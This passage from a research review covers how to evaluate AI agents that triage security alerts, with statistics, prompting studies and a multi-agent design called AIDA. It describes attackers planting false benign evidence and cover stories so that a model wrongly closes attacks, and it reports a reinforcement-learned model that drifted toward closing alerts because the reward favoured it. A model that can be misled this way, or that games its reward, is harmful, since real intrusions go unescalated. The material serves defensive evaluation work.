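*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) finds the exact version too conservative and recommends the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. Mid-p gives 0.015 here. The small difference between the two p-values can decide the result when a trial has several arms. Comparing the method with three controls gives it three chances to look better by luck, so Holm's correction requires the smallest of the three p-values to be below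 0.017, the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. If the comparison with the plain agent has the smallest p-value, it passes with mid-p and fails with the exact test, so the researchers have to choose the test before they see the results.

The statistics library *evalci* (2026) applies such a correction to every pair of models, including pairs the researcher doesn't report. Researchers who plan to claim success only if the method beats all three controls don't need the correction, because that requirement is already stricter.

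One hundred attacks is also a rather small sample. If the true rates were those in the table, a repeat of the trial would have only a 60% to 70% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 130 to 145 independent attacks. Detecting a gain of 5 points instead of 12 with the same 80% chance would take about 750, if the arms still disagreed on 24% of attacks.

### Better discrimination or more caution?

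The method could have caught those 12 extra attacks by becoming more suspicious of everything. The benign cases show whether it did.

Signal detection theory treats the agent as if it gave each case a suspicion score and escalated every case above a cutoff. The discrimination index, d-prime, is the distance between the average scores of attacks and benign cases, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the cutoff, and a higher value means that the agent is more reluctant to escalate. Both come from the two escalation rates:

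d-prime = z(share of attacks escalated) − z(share of benign cases escalated)

criterion = −½ × (z(share of attacks escalated) + z(share of benign cases escalated))

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the plain agent escalates 5% of the benign cases, its d-prime is 0.253 + 1.645, or 1.90. The table adds invented results for the other arms, including two possible outcomes for the method.

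| Arm | Attacks escalated | Benign cases escalated | d-prime | Criterion | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 0.70 | 77.5% |
| Filler | 61% | 5% | 1.92 | 0.68 | 78.0% |
| Caution | 72% | 9% | 1.92 | 0.38 | 81.5% |
| Method, benign escalations unchanged | 72% | 5% | 2.23 | 0.53 | 83.5% |
| Method, benign escalations rise | 72% | 25% | 1.26 | 0.05 | 73.5% |

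If benign escalations stay at 5%, d-prime rises to 2.23, which means the method has made the agent better at telling attacks from harmless work. If they rise to 25%, d-prime falls to 1.26. The method still catches 12 more attacks, but the agent is worse at telling attacks from harmless work than it was without the method.

The caution arm also catches 72% of the attacks, but its d-prime hardly changes, which means it has only moved the cutoff. Its balanced accuracy still rises by 4 points, so if a trial reported only that measure, readers would wrongly conclude that the arm's judgment had improved.

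Real models show the same problem. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu et al., 2026) describes two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The researchers also changed some models' readiness to act by altering their activations, and then trained models to imitate the altered versions. Neither step significantly changed how well the models distinguished questions that needed the tool from those that didn't. Accuracy rose in models that had been reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready. The agents in ALERT-BENCH were very reluctant to escalate, so almost any change that made them escalate more would probably have improved their scores.

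An agent with the plain agent's d-prime could escalate 72% of attacks if it escalated about 9.4% of benign cases. The evidence that the method improved discrimination therefore depends on the difference between 5 and about 9 benign cases in 100. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 100 runs from about 2% to 11%, which includes both rates, so a trial can have a significant result on the attacks without showing that the method did more than increase caution. With 400 benign cases and the same 5% rate, the interval would be about 3% to 8%, which excludes 9.4%.

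Published results suggest that prompts mostly change how cautious a model is. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. Each kind came in a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a fallback, such as refusing when unsure. The criterion for refusing fell from 0.51 with the vague prompts to 0.36 with the fallback prompts, so the models refused more readily. Average d-prime, which measures how well the models distinguished safe from unsafe requests, did not change significantly (2.36 with the vague prompts and 2.41 with the fallback prompts).

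One of the eight kinds of prompt told models to answer only when the evidence supported it, which is probably the closest to an alternative-explanation method. Models given these prompts had a d-prime of 2.25, compared with 2.46 when they were told to answer directly, although the direction of such differences varied between models. Because the models had nothing to search, the study couldn't show whether weighing rival explanations improves discrimination by leading an investigator to look up a record it would otherwise have missed.

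People can respond to training in the same way. The Bad News game teaches players to recognise misinformation. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a re-analysis of five experiments on such training and adds new data. In both, players became more suspicious but little or no better at telling true posts from false ones. A later preregistered study in India, *Re-examining the bad news game*, also found no significant improvement in discrimination. It varied which headlines players saw before and after the game, and found no overall increase in suspicion either. Using identical cases in every arm prevents differences between cases from being mistaken for an effect of the method.

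A change in caution can also affect d-prime slightly. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models were told what share of the texts were AI-written, then judged whether texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons. It also changed d-prime by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. Every arm should therefore receive the same information about how common attacks are, and a gain of 0.1 in d-prime is weak evidence of better discrimination.

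The d-prime index is unstable when the agent escalates hardly any benign cases. A false-escalation rate of zero would make it infinite, so Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a case to each count and one to each total. With 100 benign cases, going from one false escalation to none then raises d-prime by about 0.4, which is more than the method's gain in the example. Matched benign cases help because they are hard enough that the agent escalates some of them.

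Researchers can avoid relying on d-prime by adjusting the caution instruction on practice cases until the arm that receives it escalates about as many benign cases as the method does. They can then compare how many attacks each arm escalates. If the method still catches more, caution is unlikely to explain the difference.

### Several alerts from one intrusion

McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 100 attack cases are alerts from 20 intrusions, with five alerts each. Once the agent recognises an intrusion, it may escalate all five of its alerts, and the test would count one success as five.

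*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* had this problem because each pair of respondents answered several questions, and it uses an adjusted version of McNemar's test. For alerts, the researchers would first calculate a net share for each intrusion, which is its rescued alerts minus its newly closed ones, divided by its total. The test statistic is then:

χ² = (sum of the net shares)² ÷ (sum of the squared net shares)

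If 18 intrusions have one rescued alert each and six have one newly closed alert each, with four intrusions in both groups, the statistic is 9.0 and the p-value is about 0.003. If the same 18 rescues instead come from only four intrusions (5, 5, 5 and 3) and the six new closures from two others (5 and 1), the statistic falls to 1.3 and the p-value rises to about 0.25. The adjustment is only approximate when so few intrusions contribute, but the second result still gives little reason to expect the method to work on a new intrusion.

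Tsegai and colleagues found that their simplest design differed significantly in accuracy from the other four, with a p-value of about 0.001 for the closest of them. The test treated 1,247 alerts as separate cases, but all the attack alerts came from one scenario. The result is good evidence about those alerts, but it can't show whether the designs would rank the same way on another intrusion.

For d-prime or a trial with many runs, it's easier to resample whole intrusions. The researchers draw intrusions at random with replacement, keeping each attack with its matched benign case, and recalculate the difference between the arms. They repeat this several thousand times to get a confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for comparing two models on paired and clustered questions, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*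 (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends them to any number of models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

### Chance differences between runs

The same agent can give different verdicts on the same alert. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks. With identical settings, the gap between an agent's best and worst scores over ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature (the amount of deliberate randomness in a model's output) to zero did not remove the variation. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 15.5% in all of five attempts, and 52.9% in at least one of five.

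In a paired trial, these chance changes go in both directions and add noise without favouring either arm. They favour the method if the researchers run it only on attacks that the plain agent has already closed. If each of the 40 closed attacks had a 20% chance of a different verdict on a second run, a method that did nothing would appear to correct eight of them, and it could not close any others.

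A sensible trial runs every arm several times on every case and averages the verdicts for each case, so five runs on 100 attacks count as 100 observations, not 500. Reporting how many attacks the agent closes in every run, and how many in only some, also helps a SOC decide whether a second run would catch attacks that the first one closed. Researchers can check the whole procedure by comparing the plain agent with itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with its models. If these comparisons show a significant difference much more than 5% of the time, something is wrong with the analysis.

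### Tuning, shortcuts and new attacks

Developers improve prompts by reading failures and revising. If those failures come from the test cases, the final score partly measures how well the prompt fits those cases. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed research on language models in security and found that in 65.2% of the papers, test data or other information that should have been unavailable had leaked, or probably leaked, into training.

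The practice cases should come from different intrusions, since other alerts from the same intrusion can teach the same habits. The controls should also get as much tuning as the method. If a developer writes 20 drafts of the method's prompt and one of the caution instruction, the method may outperform the instruction because of the extra drafting. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote three versions of every prompt, which is an easy way to check that a result doesn't depend on one lucky wording.

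A method can also appear to work because the agent relies on an incidental feature, like the detection rule that identified nearly every attack alert in ALERT-BENCH. Dong and colleagues looked for such features by training a simple classifier on the text of their questions. The classifier did no better than chance on new situations involving tools it hadn't seen. A triage trial could give a similar classifier only the alert and the planted record. If the classifier can separate the attacks from the matched benign cases, the agent may be able to do so without investigating.

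Attack types left out of training are a harder test and can reverse a result. Canale first trained a small triage model on labelled examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. When training had covered every attack type in the test, reinforcement learning appeared to cut wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6% of attack alerts. Canale then repeated the process with ten attack types left out of training. On those types, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts before reinforcement learning and between 43% and 86% after it, across six runs. The two experiments started from different models, and the first had only one run, so they cannot be compared cleanly. Still, a developer who tested only familiar attacks would have deployed the version that was worse on new ones.

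An alternative-explanation method could fail in the same way if its prompt lists the innocent explanations that appear in the test. The final test should include cover stories and attack types that nobody used while developing the method.

### Judges from the same model family

The main outcome can be scored without a judge, but grading the agent's reasoning requires one, and the judge may favour models related to it. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judge models graded conversations about customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to its own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that such an advantage can reflect both bias and real differences in quality.

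If every arm uses the same model, this preference should mostly cancel out. It won't cancel if only the method arm adds a second model, or if the method produces text in a style the judge prefers. Using judges from two other model families is a partial safeguard. Hiding the arm's name also helps, though a report that lists three rival explanations may reveal it anyway.

### What zero errors can show

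A method that makes no errors in a small test may still make them fairly often. If the true rate of wrongful closure is r, the chance of seeing none in 25 independent attacks is (1 − r)²⁵. This falls to 5% when r is about 11%, so after a perfect result on 25 attacks, the 95% upper bound on r is about 11%, or one attack in nine.

Canale's complete pipeline lost no attacks in three simulated runs, but lost four in the next three. Only 25 of the attacks detected in the first three runs depended on the model's verdicts. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 attacks without an error.

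### What to report

Researchers should fix the main outcome, the allowed rise in load and the statistical tests before they run the final cases. They should measure the load on a sample of ordinary alerts, not on a test set that is half attacks. If the method newly escalates 30 of 2,000 ordinary alerts and newly closes 10, the load rises by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.6. That result meets a limit of 2 points but doesn't establish that the rise is below 1.5.

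Cost can matter as much as load. The five designs that Tsegai and colleagues compared cost between $0.016 and $0.107 per alert. In the invented queue of 10,000 alerts a week, switching from the cheapest design to the most expensive would add about $910 a week. If the switch raised the escalation rate for the queue's 50 attack alerts by 12 percentage points, the SOC would catch six more of them, at about $150 each.

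| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | False-negative rate in each arm, with rescued and newly closed attacks counted separately and a confidence interval for the difference |
| Allowed rise in load | The limit set in advance, and the measured change on ordinary alerts with its confidence interval |
| Discrimination | Escalation rates for attacks and matched benign cases, d-prime and criterion for every arm |
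| Subgroup with planted evidence | The same results for attacks with and without a false innocent explanation, and for cover stories not used in development |
| Evidence dependence | The change in closing rate when the agent can't retrieve the justifying records, compared with losing other records |
| Sample | Number of separate intrusions, alerts per intrusion, runs per case and attack types held out |
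| Development | Which cases the developers used to tune prompts, and how many drafts each arm had |
| Judges | The models used, their families, and which results depend on them |
| Cost | Model calls, searches, text processed, time and money per alert in every arm |

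## Have alternative-explanation methods reduced wrongful closures?

None of the studies described here shows that making a model investigator weigh rival explanations reduces wrongful closures. The most promising result comes from AIDA, a system with an agent that argues against each verdict. AIDA closed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the best of five simpler designs closed 40.4%, but that agent doesn't seem to have caused the difference. Researchers have tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) in several trials with people, mostly with disappointing results.

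### Trials of ACH with people

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested ACH on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then had to use it, while the rest worked as they liked.

Each analyst judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the local population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). They also had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each fact was in every tribe. By Bayes' rule, the man most likely belonged to the tribe with 30% of the population, with a probability of 46%.

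| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the evidence distinguished the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group handled the evidence more thoroughly but was no more accurate. Neglect of the population shares may explain part of this. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its population share shows how strongly the 12 facts alone supported that tribe. The facts supported the smallest tribe about as strongly as the correct one, which was six times larger, so an analyst who ignored the shares had little reason to prefer the correct tribe.

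Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) has no step for base rates. A model investigator that followed it literally could start by treating attack and maintenance as equally likely, although most alerts are harmless. It would probably close fewer attacks as benign, but only because it escalated more alerts of every kind.

The trial is too small to settle whether ACH improves accuracy. A 95% confidence interval for the difference in right answers runs from about −24 to +29 percentage points. The analysts also didn't follow the procedure closely. Only five of the 25 judged the tribes solely by the evidence against them, as ACH requires, and 19 combined the evidence for and against. A language model might follow the steps more closely, but any faults in the steps would then affect its conclusions.

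Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, examined the probabilities that the same 50 analysts gave for the tribes. The ACH group's probabilities were marginally less accurate and less coherent (coherent probabilities follow rules such as all four adding up to 100%).

Other experiments give ACH little more support. Whitesmith (2019) used an intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe an earlier study of 24 people in which ACH did reduce confirmation bias, but only among people with no analysis experience.

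A trial by Maegherman and colleagues (2020) is closer to alert triage because the participants, 191 law students investigating a suspect, chose what evidence to collect. Some learned ACH and the rest only read about cognitive bias. Both groups asked more questions that could clear the suspect than questions that could incriminate them, and rated the suspect's guilt similarly. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

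Karvetski and Mandel (2020) point out in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that earlier evaluations of ACH used numerical evidence that participants could assume was accurate. In the tribes task, the captured man had taken a truth serum, so participants could not benefit from the ACH step of asking how far the conclusion depends on items that might be false. That is the most useful question to ask about a forged change ticket.

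### Similar prompts for language models

None of the security studies described here gives a model investigator the ACH procedure and counts its wrongful closures. In the closest test, *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the conclusions from 988 cases taken from scientific papers, accident reports and similar documents, then asked 15 models for hypotheses worth investigating. Each model did this once unaided and once with a library of 12 techniques from intelligence analysis, including ACH. A judge model then compared the answers in pairs.

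The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5 won 12% of its comparisons unaided and 21% with the techniques, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72% to 57%. Most of Opus's loss came from the scientific cases, which asked for a single hypothesis. On the 146 cases about failures in computer systems, the most like security work, ratings rose for ten models and fell for five. The changes ranged from −27 to +51 points, compared with a gap of about 380 points between the best and worst unaided models.

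In some cases, a model used the techniques to generate several plausible explanations and then left most of them out of its final answer. An investigator that did this would have considered theft and then dropped it before reaching a verdict. The study can't separate the effect of ACH from the effects of the other 11 techniques. It also scores the hypotheses themselves, and a model could propose excellent ones and still wrongly close the alert.

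Prompts of this kind have done little to improve forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) added 37 instructions, one at a time, to a plain request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. Listing pros and cons, imagining different outcomes and simulating a debate each changed the Brier score by less than 0.01, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

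Two instructions clearly reduced accuracy. Asking a model to propose several answers before selecting one raised its Brier score by 0.033, and asking it to reason in Bayesian terms raised it by 0.030. The models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so these are increases of around 15%. Both instructions also moved forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13 percentage points with the plain request, 17.5 when the model proposed several answers, and 20 when it used Bayesian reasoning. The extra steps seem to have made the models more confident without giving them better grounds for confidence.

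The most promising instructions were to start from how often similar events happen, which most of the ACH analysts failed to do. These instructions improved accuracy significantly in a simple analysis, but not in the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and models. A second experiment with longer prompts and two reasoning models found no reliable improvement either. All these models are now old, and none of them could search for evidence, so the results are weak evidence about prompts that lead an investigator to look up another record.

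### When a model reviews its own verdict

Two of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH make the model reconsider its verdict before finishing. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own investigation, and in Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions to check its verdict. Tsegai and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after these reviews. Some counts in the last two rows below are calculated from their published scores.

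| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed | 95 | 157 |
| Wrong verdicts corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Right verdicts made wrong | 79 | 132 |
| Attack alerts closed, before and after review | 109, then 115 | 104, then 158 |
| Benign alerts escalated, before and after review | 8, then 65 | 16, then 69 |

The imbalance arises partly because about nine in ten of the first verdicts were right, so a review had far more opportunities to do harm than good. Self-Refine changed 14% of its wrong verdicts and 7% of its right ones, and Chain-of-Verification changed 21% and 12%. Both methods therefore did better than changing verdicts at random, but to correct as many verdicts as they spoiled, they would have had to change wrong verdicts at about ten times the rate of right ones.

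This doesn't account for the poor results on attack alerts, where nearly half of the first verdicts were wrong. Chain-of-Verification at first correctly escalated 121 attack alerts and wrongly closed 104. Its review then closed at least 63 of the 121 and corrected at most 25 of the 104.

Self-Refine shifted verdicts toward suspicion overall, but it also closed six more attack alerts than before. It made 74 of its 95 changes without retrieving a new record, so most of the changes came from reinterpreting existing evidence. Tsegai and colleagues blame the shared context, in which the reviewer reads the reasoning that produced the first verdict. Their comparison can't confirm this, because they did not run the same review in a fresh context.

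### How AIDA works

AIDA is the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed in response. It divides the investigation between three agents, all running on the same model:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. An ordinary program runs them and writes the results to a shared record, keeping failed searches apart from searches that found nothing.
2. The Strategist commits to a verdict, cites the evidence for it and states its confidence.
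3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict, or that some specific evidence is missing. It can't run searches itself.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. It needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate. To close, it needs positive evidence of harmless activity or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can order another round, up to a total of three.

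In one case, an alert reported a successful mail login. The Strategist found seven logins to the same account in three minutes, decided that a script was responsible, and proposed to escalate with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed and closed the alert, which was in fact harmless.

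On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA closed seven of the 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign ones. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, closed 91 attack alerts, and AIDA escalated 86 of these. AIDA cost about $0.109 per alert, compared with $0.016 for Direct-Prompt.

### What caused the fall in missed attacks?

The Judge's final verdict differed from the Strategist's on only 31 alerts. All 31 were harmless alerts that the Strategist had proposed to escalate and the Judge closed. The Judge never escalated an attack that the Strategist had proposed to close, and it never ordered a second round. The Strategist must therefore have proposed to escalate all 218 of the attack alerts that AIDA caught, before either of the other agents was involved.

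This lets us work out how the Strategist would have done alone on the same alerts. The table uses the discrimination index (d-prime) and criterion from the previous section, with the same small correction for counts near zero. A higher d-prime means better discrimination, and a higher criterion means more reluctance to escalate.

| | Attack alerts closed | Benign alerts escalated | d-prime | Criterion |
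|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 | 3.2 | 1.37 |
| AIDA's Strategist alone | 7 of 225 | 43 of 1,022 | 3.6 | −0.06 |
| Full AIDA | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 | 4.1 | 0.21 |

The Strategist escalated far more readily than Direct-Prompt. It may also have been slightly better at telling attacks from harmless activity, but Direct-Prompt's d-prime depends on a single false escalation, so the gap of 0.3 or 0.4 is unreliable. Most of the fall in missed attacks therefore seems to reflect a greater readiness to escalate. The Adversary and the Judge improved discrimination, but entirely by removing false alarms.

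A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Tsegai and colleagues tested the effect of removing agents one at a time, using 300 of the alerts, 54 of them from the attack.

| Agents used | Attack alerts closed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, with the Adversary deciding | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
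| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone caught as many attacks as the full system (recall 0.926) while processing less than a fifth as much text. Adding the Adversary to the other two agents raised the F score by 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.020 to 0.061, so the experiment found no reliable benefit from its challenge. Only the Judge made a significant difference. With so few attacks, differences of one or two missed alerts could easily be chance.

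The Strategist may have done much better than the five designs, which used the same model and search tools, partly because of its instructions. Its prompt states that missing an attack is much worse than escalating a harmless alert, and that closing is the higher-stakes decision. The model is told to try other searches when one finds little, not to treat an empty search as evidence that the alert is benign, and to prefer escalation if the alert itself contains signs of an attacker's tools. The paper prints these instructions but not the prompts of the five designs, so readers can't tell whether those designs received similar advice.

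Better searching is another possible explanation. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the other designs searched about equally for both. It always retrieved at least one record before giving a verdict on an attack alert. But the instructions could have caused this too. AIDA also had few empty searches on attack alerts, but this may be partly because it escalated early and so had few chances to get an empty result.

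The test set also suited the Strategist's instructions because nearly all the attack alerts in it were web scans, which a model can often recognise without searching.

Giving Direct-Prompt the Strategist's advice about costs and empty searches would separate these explanations. If it then missed about as few attacks as AIDA, the three-agent structure would be unnecessary for reducing misses. A second test could keep AIDA's structure and remove the advice. Tsegai and colleagues report neither test, so nobody knows how much of the fall from 40.4% to 3.1% came from the structure rather than the few sentences of advice in the prompt.

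AIDA's challenge step might cause a wrongful closure when an intruder has planted evidence of innocent activity. In the mail case, the alert was harmless, and the Adversary's explanation, that a mail program had reconnected, was reasonable and fitted the evidence, but no record confirmed it. In an attack with a false change ticket, the same kind of objection could lead the Judge to close a case that the Strategist had correctly marked for escalation. This didn't happen with any of the 218 attack alerts, but ALERT-BENCH contains no planted benign evidence.

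The Adversary also depends on what the Strategist finds. In the one attack AIDA missed on the second recording, the search returned only the original alert, and all three agents accepted that as enough evidence.

Results varied greatly when other models ran the same three-agent system on the 300 alerts. Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1, missing four of the 54 attack alerts. Gemma 4 31B missed none but escalated 31 of the 246 benign alerts. GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts, and Llama 3.1 8B missed 49. Extra rounds corrected seven of GPT-OSS's verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, but for Llama 3.1 8B they corrected 18 verdicts and made 33 correct ones wrong.

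### Prompts that tell a model to hold back

Research in medicine shows that an instruction to be careful can have a large effect by itself. Handler and colleagues also tried a safety prompt in the test where they removed the right answer from half of the multiple-choice questions. The prompt instructed the five models to abstain unless they were highly confident, on the grounds that withholding judgment is always safer than guessing. With the prompt, the average rate of choosing an answer when none was right fell from about 70% to 48%.

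On one of the two question sets, Grok 3 improved the most, with its rate falling from 75% to 29%, but it also became less accurate on answerable questions. For the other four models, the rate fell from about 69% to 52%, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by only one percentage point. This suggests that the prompt did more than make these models answer less often, but it is not conclusive, because a model would also keep its accuracy if the only answerable questions it abstained on were ones it would have got wrong.

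The prompt was less effective in open-ended conversations. On 861 ordinary health questions, it reduced premature answers by 4 to 8 percentage points. On 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe advice, the average rate fell from 78% to 65%, and every model still answered prematurely more than half the time.

The models also answered too early more often when a case looked less dangerous. Among cases that lacked information, models without the safety prompt did so in 73% to 96% of those that seemed low-risk and 5% to 36% of those that might be urgent. A seeded attack belongs with the low-risk cases because the planted evidence makes it look harmless. A general instruction to be careful may therefore help least with seeded attacks, where a SOC most needs it, though nobody has tested this with security alerts.

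### Limiting what the model may close

A SOC can also restrict which alerts a model can close. In the complete pipeline that Canale tested, the detection software gives every alert a risk score from 0 to 1. Rare, severe alerts and those scoring 0.9 or more go straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9.

Over the first three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 of the 209 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these to analysts, leaving 25 that the model could wrongly close. Canale tried several models in this role. Three were versions of one small model trained on labelled alerts. One was trained with a single pass through the examples, another with two passes, and the third with one pass followed by reinforcement learning.

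| Model | Attacks lost (of 25) | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one pass | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one pass and reinforcement learning | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two passes | 0 | 10.2 |

The policy protected the 102 attacks completely, because no model's verdict affected them. It protected the other 25 much less, and the one-pass model missed most of them. The small models gave every verdict a confidence of 0.9, so the confidence limit never blocked one.

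Even Gemini 4 did not repeat its perfect result and missed four attacks in the three later runs. Two of these were of types that Canale had not used when tuning the detection rules, for which the risk score is least reliable. Across the first three runs, the pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types used for tuning and only 17% of the others. Attacks that the software underrates are more likely to reach the model, while those it misses never raise an alert.

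Canale also replayed the first three runs without the limits on closing. Gemini 4 would have missed four more attacks and left analysts with 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. The scored periods lasted four and a half days in total, so the limits added about 11 false alarms and caught four more attacks, or roughly three false alarms per attack. That is a small burden, but the simulation had far more attacks than a real company. With a hundredth as many, the same limits would add nearly 300 false alarms for each additional attack caught.

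The limits also help against cover stories. When another model repeatedly tried to explain attacks as innocent, the limits reduced the share of targeted attacks that flash-lite closed from 56% to 30%. For Gemini 4, the share fell from 17% to 8%. An adaptive attacker then tried to hide seven attacks from the complete pipeline and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but both times the attack had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

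The advantage of these limits is that a SOC can work out in advance which attacks they cover, though only for attacks that the detection software rates correctly. They don't make the model better at judging alerts.

### Training a model to close fewer attacks

Canale also tried to improve the small model's judgment with reinforcement learning, but the reward favoured closing. Under the reward described earlier, closing an alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it to review earns 0.5p, where p is the chance of an attack, so closing pays whenever p is below 0.4. The model could also call an alert malicious, which earned 1 point if it was right and cost half a point if it was wrong:

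calling it malicious = p − 0.5 × (1 − p) = 1.5p − 0.5

This beats review whenever the chance of an attack is above 50%, so review is the best choice only between 40% and 50%. But a SOC would want a person to look at many alerts that are much less likely than that to be attacks.

A larger penalty for closing an attack should lower the threshold of 0.4. With a penalty of c points instead of 1, closing earns more reward on average when p is below 1 ÷ (1.5 + c). A SOC that considers one missed attack as bad as 80 false escalations would need a penalty of about 80 points. Canale tried a penalty of 5 in two runs, with mixed results. The model closed 43% and 70% of the attack alerts of types left out of training, compared with 57% and 68% under the original reward.

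The training method may explain why the larger penalty had so little effect. It samples several answers to the same alert, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's spread. If half the answers to an attack alert close it and half send it to review, the closures score −1 and the reviews +1, whether the original penalty was 1 point or 80. The larger penalty affects the result only when a group contains a third kind of answer.

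Canale suggests that the model learned to close cases because the reward favoured it, and that unfamiliar attacks were affected most because the model considered them least likely to be attacks. The experiments can't confirm this because the model always stated the same confidence, whatever probability it assigned to an attack. Each run also had few examples to learn from, since only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers contained differences that the method could use.

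A second pass through the labelled examples worked better than reinforcement learning. It reduced wrongful closures from 36% to 13% of alerts for unfamiliar types of attack, and from 11% to 2% for familiar types. The model still closed 89% of false alarms, the same share as after one pass, so it had become better at telling attacks from harmless activity, not just more cautious. In the complete pipeline, however, the two-pass model left analysts with 10.2 false alarms a day, compared with 2.2 after one pass, so part of its advantage there came from escalating more alerts.

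The training did not require the model to weigh rival explanations. Bi and colleagues included rival explanations in their training examples, as a ledger of hypotheses, and this made their model's decisions depend more on the evidence. But they tested it on accident and incident reports. Nobody has yet trained a model investigator on such examples and counted how many real attacks it wrongly closes as benign.
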